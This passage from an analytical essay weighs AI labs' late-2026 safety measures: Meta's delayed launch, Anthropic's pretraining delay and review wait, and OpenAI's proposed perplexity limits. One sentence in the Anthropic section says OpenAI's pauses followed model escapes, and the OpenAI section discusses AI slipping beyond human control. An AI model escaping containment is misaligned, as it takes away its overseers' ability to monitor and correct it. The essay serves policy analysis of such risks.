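The evidence about Meta's delay comes mainly from the company. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang says that he and Zuckerberg put off the launch of Muse "for months" as part of making safety a top focus. He doesn't name a test that Muse failed or a condition that it later met. A company may also delay a model because it isn't good enough to compete, and an outsider couldn't tell from the delay alone which reason applied. Meta could also keep improving its technology during the delay, so it may have given up sales but not much progress.

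Wang published his longer warning on 22 November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he criticised the industry's "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wanted the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path." The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian thought the obvious alternative was to stop training frontier models and negotiate with China, but he also thought this would take power away from the industry's leaders.

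Wang did mention one specific proposal, Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory, including Meta's, to use most of its computing power to serve people and customers rather than to improve AI with AI. This could reduce the danger of an intelligence explosion. It would also suit Meta, which already has an enormous number of users to serve, and it would restrain rivals that were ahead in automating research. Wang posted his warning two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude. That result might have alarmed Wang as a citizen, a competitor or both.

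Meta's spending shows that it still wants to compete. In June 2025 it invested about $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, and hired him to lead its superintelligence laboratory, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). Wang could fear the technology and still want Meta to have it first, but he doesn't explain in his warning why Meta should.

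### Anthropic's delay

In his speech at Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, Amodei defended the company's promise to adjust the pace of training and releases to what safety required. He said the company would keep its principles under commercial and political pressure. Eleven days later, in the second part of his essay, he announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed escapes.

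Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Unlike publishing an essay, moving experienced researchers takes away time they could have spent making the next model more capable.

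Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this would help to prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately improves the next. However, the wait slows the company only a little. If the new model would double the pace of research, the company loses seven days of progress at the new pace. If it would make research ten times as fast, the company loses less than 13 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would lose the company 30 days in the first case and 54 in the second.

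The delay to the next model is a larger sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and OpenAI's best model was almost level with Anthropic's. Anthropic's February policy would probably not have required it to slow down with such a small lead, so here the company acted more cautiously than it had pledged to.

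A wish to win at any cost would not explain that very well, but some of the work also helps a company compete. Better security, for instance, makes it harder for rivals to steal the new model, so even a company that was trying to win could justify a short delay for it. Fear of rivals does less to explain why Anthropic would move capabilities researchers to alignment.

Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 after the announcement, having fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. They must already have recovered to about $91.50 before the news. Investors may have liked the caution, or been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. Amodei could not have been sure how they would react when he put off the training.

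Avoiding stricter regulation had also become a more likely motive by then. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and some of the party's allies wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development. A company facing that prospect might propose milder rules and adopt a few voluntary measures to show that such rules could work. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made the related accusation that rules only the largest laboratories could afford to follow would let them write the law and shut others out.

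Amodei's proposals fit this accusation only partly. He would apply the rules to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, though a smaller company would face the cost of complying if it caught up. He would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal government and would keep companies liable for harm. A company that wanted only to limit regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, so his proposals would make the race slower and safer, but Anthropic would stay in it.

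### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders asked for a different restraint. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has seen "transformative" abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37 per cent at 0.99 and 40 per cent at 0.91, and would give it about 50 per cent at 0.70.

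Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say how to measure the required progress in monitoring or who would verify it, and mentions no response from a rival. A limit that models will not reach for years would require no sacrifice from OpenAI, while one at 0.70 might stop its next model. Pachocki also disclosed that OpenAI's progress in pretraining had accelerated steeply in 2026, so the company was moving faster towards any limit the industry might choose.

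Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. In their own essay on 30 November, he and Brockman went further, arguing that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it became too intelligent. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of the future. In an interview reported by EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman said the two men agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards.

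OpenAI accepted one immediate disadvantage by publishing its perplexity figures, which show competitors how far it has progressed. But a common measure would also reveal Anthropic's and Google's progress, and a common limit would restrain whichever company was ahead. A company could therefore support the proposal because it fears losing control of its models or because it fears losing the race.

### Promises kept by December

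Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. OpenAI made the same promise, and the pilot review by METR and Redwood shows some willingness to let outsiders find embarrassing faults. But a single review falls short of the continuing, employee-like access that Altman endorsed, and OpenAI has not matched Anthropic's waiting period or its delay before pretraining.

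Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan without committing to a date or a limit, so neither has broken a promise. Google's run of new models suggests that Hassabis's endorsement did not slow its releases. Both xAI and Google signed the White House accord, but it sets no limit on speed, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

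Anthropic's own measures are also easy to reverse. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. He has said he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment by January. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, while its competitors continue to release new models.
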